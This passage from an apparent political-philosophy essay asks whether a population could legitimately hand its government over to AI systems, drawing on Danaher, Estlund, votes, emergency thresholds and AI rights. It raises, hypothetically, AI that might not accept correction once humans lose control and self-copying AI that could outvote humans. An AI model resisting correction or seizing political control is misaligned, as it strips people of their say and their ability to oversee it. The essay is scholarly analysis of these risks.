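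To judge the limited proposal, then, voters would need to predict whether the system would accept correction. They would have much less to predict than Arneson's view requires, because they could ignore incomes, happiness and what life under the system would feel like. But they would still have to predict how the system would behave once people could no longer force it to obey, which is the prediction current alignment research is least able to support.

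### Rule by algorithm

Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that governments could lose legitimacy long before any handover. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms shape how officials and citizens make decisions, for example by searching financial records for likely tax evaders. He thinks both results and procedures matter. Someone who cared only about results might have to accept cruelty to a witness if it made the verdict more accurate, while someone who cared only about procedure might have to accept a plainly harmful decision because everyone had taken part.

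His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less room to do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy. He illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so that very different products sit side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the computer's directions. He thinks a government that coerces people owes them more than a general explanation like this, and that they must be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on.

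A right to human review wouldn't fully solve the problem, because most citizens would have to trust experts to explain the algorithm, which would shift power to the experts. But Danaher doesn't recommend simply resisting algorithms, because they can help collect taxes that pay for public services, and careful design might make them less biased than officials. He concludes pessimistically that people may have to live with a trade-off.

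Danaher's demand for understanding doesn't capture what is most troubling about a handover. Suppose an AI government published a clear explanation of every decision, but nobody could overrule it. People would understand their government perfectly and still have no say in it. Someone who objected to AI rule only because it was opaque would have to drop the objection if researchers learned to explain how the systems reasoned. (Rost thinks that some of a superintelligent system's reasoning might be beyond human understanding even with perfect tools.)

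*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights and of rulers' obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have obligations as human rulers do, so the paper concludes that the usual standards of legitimacy apply to them with less force.

A supporter of AI rule could go further and argue that if AI systems governed everyone, no citizen would rule over any other, and people might be more equal than in a democracy where rich donors have extra influence. This is a good reply to someone who objects only to some people being placed above others, but a poor one to Pettit, because a system that can decide to imprison you has power over you whether or not it has obligations. The equality might also be an illusion, because the people who built the systems could have kept hidden influence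 over them.

Other writers have asked how people could authorise what AI systems decide. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) proposes that the public should help write the principles that AI systems follow. This would be better than leaving the principles to a company. But *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that when an algorithm applies people's principles to a situation nobody foresaw, people have not authored its decision. It says that authorisation must end with a human decision-maker.

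*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) considers whether AI could replace voting by working out what the population wants, and concludes that even a very sophisticated system should not. An election turns votes into a result through a process everyone can see, which is not true of how a language model combines millions of opinions. Current models can also produce plausible reasons for almost anything.

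### A vote with 80% in favour

Some people already support the idea of AI rule. *What Government by Algorithm Might Look Like* (2020) cites a survey in which approval was highest in the Netherlands, at 45%. In the same year, SyRI, an algorithm that predicted welfare fraud, set off a public protest there, so people who like the idea may still dislike a particular use.

Suppose a country has 12.5 million people, 10 million of whom can vote, and 8 million vote for a handover. The vote is free and fair, and everyone understands the question. Unlike the president's decree, this transfer has the approval of 80% of eligible voters.

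The majority can rightly decide many things. They can take AI advice on every question and choose representatives who promise to follow it. They can agree to let an AI system settle disputes among themselves, as companies agree to use an arbitrator. They can also have AI systems run the railways or assess taxes, even though 2 million people object, because a later majority could reverse the decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) treats whether to use an AI system as the first thing people should decide together.

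In a handover, the majority would also give away the other 2 million people's share of power. People who lose an ordinary election can try to win the next one, but after a handover they could persuade all their neighbours and still change nothing. The 8 million can't give up only their own share, because a country can't give the final say to both an AI government and a human one.

The 2.5 million people who can't vote, most of them children, would lose their future say as well. The 8 million who voted for the handover are only 64% of the people alive. If 150,000 children are born each year, people born since the vote will outnumber those 8 million after about 53 years.

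These children's lack of consent isn't a sufficient objection, because nobody alive today consented to the American constitution, and every generation leaves the next with debts and borders it didn't choose. The difference is that later generations can amend a constitution or renegotiate a debt. Thomas Jefferson, whom Forethought quotes, thought that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that a law enforced beyond its time was "an act of force and not of right". *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* also argues that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents people from contesting it later.

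Refusing a handover also affects people who have no say in the decision. If human government later led to a nuclear war, today's children would suffer because their parents voted to keep human government. But until the war they could choose differently, whereas a handover would remove that choice.

A larger majority would help less than it might seem. With 99% in favour, 100,000 voters would still lose their say for good, and even a unanimous vote would bind people not yet born. On Estlund's view, a single reasonable objection is enough to make the handover illegitimate, however few people share it. On Arneson's view, the vote is some evidence that a handover would go well, but it has no authority of its own, so the approval of the 80% doesn't make the handover right if they are wrong.

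The country could instead hold two votes ten years apart, and let people take back control at any time in between. By the second vote, about 1.5 million more people would have reached voting age, and everyone would have lived under AI government. This is much fairer to the young, but it brings back Paul's problem about changing preferences. If ten years of AI rule had made people stop caring about governing themselves, a second majority would show what they had come to want, but not necessarily that they had been right to give up their say.

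### When a great benefit or danger is at stake

If a handover were the only way to prevent a war that would kill half the population, most people would think it absurd to refuse because 20% had voted against it. If a large enough danger can override people's right to a say, voters still need a forecast of how large the danger is.

Estlund presses a similar objection against democracy, including his own defence of it. He compares the right to an equal say with the right to run your own life. Adults are usually allowed to make their own mistakes, but parents may stop a small child from making serious ones. Parents may do this only if the child is below some level of competence and they can prevent serious errors. Knowing better isn't enough, since a brilliant adult may not take over the life of a merely competent one. If a large enough gap in competence can justify interfering with a person's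 own life, it is hard to see why it could never justify unequal political power, especially since bad voting harms other people. Estlund thinks there may be an answer, but that defenders of democracy have to give one.

The comparison with children supports much less than a handover. Parents' authority ends when the child grows up, and courts can remove it earlier if the parents abuse it. An AI system that governed people as parents govern children would prepare them to take over from it.

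Some people refuse to make any exception. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, said in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Taken literally, this position requires no forecast of the results, because no benefit could be large enough to justify giving up control. It also leaves open which humans should have control. Forethought warns that a company or country that controlled superintelligence could become something like a world government. Most people would then have no say, even though humans would still be in control.

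In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV proposed a narrower limit, telling AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). A country could respect this limit and still let AI systems run its railways. But the oversight would have to be real, and *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* reports that human oversight of algorithms used in bail, immigration and welfare decisions increasingly exists in name only.

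A less absolute response is to set a threshold. Suppose that people may override the right to a say only if this lowers the risk of catastrophe over the next century by at least 20 percentage points. On the invented figures used earlier, the risk is 39% under human government and 10% after a handover, so the 29-point reduction meets the threshold. But if AI advice under human rule would also cut the risk to 10%, a handover would reduce it no further and so would not meet the threshold.

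The threshold makes the forecast easier, since voters only need to know whether a handover would reduce the total risk by at least 20 points. They may still be unable to tell. If the risk from a handover could be anywhere from 5% to 25%, the reduction could be anywhere from 14 to 34 points. It is also hard to say why the threshold should be 20 points rather than 10 or 40.

A burden of proof deals with this uncertainty better. People who want to take away everyone's final say would have to show, to a high standard, that the benefit passes the threshold. If nobody could show this, the country would keep human government, so not knowing the results would no longer prevent a decision.

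Estlund treats symmetrical power as the starting point because people have a claim not to live under others' one-sided power, even if they have always lived under it. The burden of justification would therefore fall on those who wanted AI rule even in a country that AI systems already governed. This gives an answer to supporters of a handover who might object that placing the burden on them favours human rule only because we are used to it.

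Another reason to place the burden there is that a country that wrongly refuses can change its mind. How good a reason this is depends on the cost of waiting. If human government carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year, waiting ten years for better evidence carries a risk of

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

This might be worth it to avoid a permanent mistake. But if the danger is 5% a year, the total risk of waiting rises to about 40%, and insisting on strong proof could be reckless. So voters still need a rough idea of the danger they are in now. That is easier to estimate than the risks of AI rule, because they can base it partly on experience of human government.

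Even a grave emergency wouldn't justify every transfer of power. If giving AI systems control of missile defences for six months would prevent a war, the danger would justify only those six months. A permanent handover would be justified only if nothing temporary would work. Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency ended, but that risk is a reason to limit temporary powers carefully rather than grant permanent ones.

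### When human control is itself unjust

The case for keeping human control assumes that people share that control. Suppose a small ethnic group rules a country and denies everyone else the vote. If AI systems took over and treated everyone fairly, most people would lose no political power, because they had none. The rulers could not appeal to Estlund's symmetry in their defence, since they held power over people who had none over them.

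Democracies have a milder version of this problem. Danaher reports the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that some of the unease about automated decisions comes from a privileged majority, who can rely on human officials to be biased in their favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this, and notes that algorithms can copy human biases. Still, minorities that the police regularly mistreat have less reason than most people to value human discretion.

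In both cases an AI government might be a great improvement, and if the oppression were terrible enough and nothing else could end it, people might be justified in accepting one. But the excluded majority would be exchanging one ruler they couldn't remove for another. They have been wrongly denied a share of power, and a handover would deny it to them permanently. If AI systems could remove the ruling group, they could also hold a fair election and step aside.

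Human control could also be unjust to AI systems. Chin and colleagues report that Nyholm compares some forms of control over others to slavery, which suggests that certain kinds of control over AI may be wrong. Vacek replied that limited but considerable control would be desirable. Whether control is unjust to AI systems depends largely on whether they can suffer or have interests of their own, which nobody knows. Forethought suggests that if they might, people could give them rights to good treatment and to payment for their work. The Pope warned in the same October speech that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

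A society can stop mistreating a group without handing its government over to them. When countries abolished slavery, justice required them to free the people they had enslaved and give them equal rights, including the vote, but not to make them rulers over everyone else. With AI systems, though, equal rights could have the same effect as a handover. If a system can copy itself, one voter could become 11 million overnight, and in a country with 10 million human voters, the copies could outvote the humans in every election.
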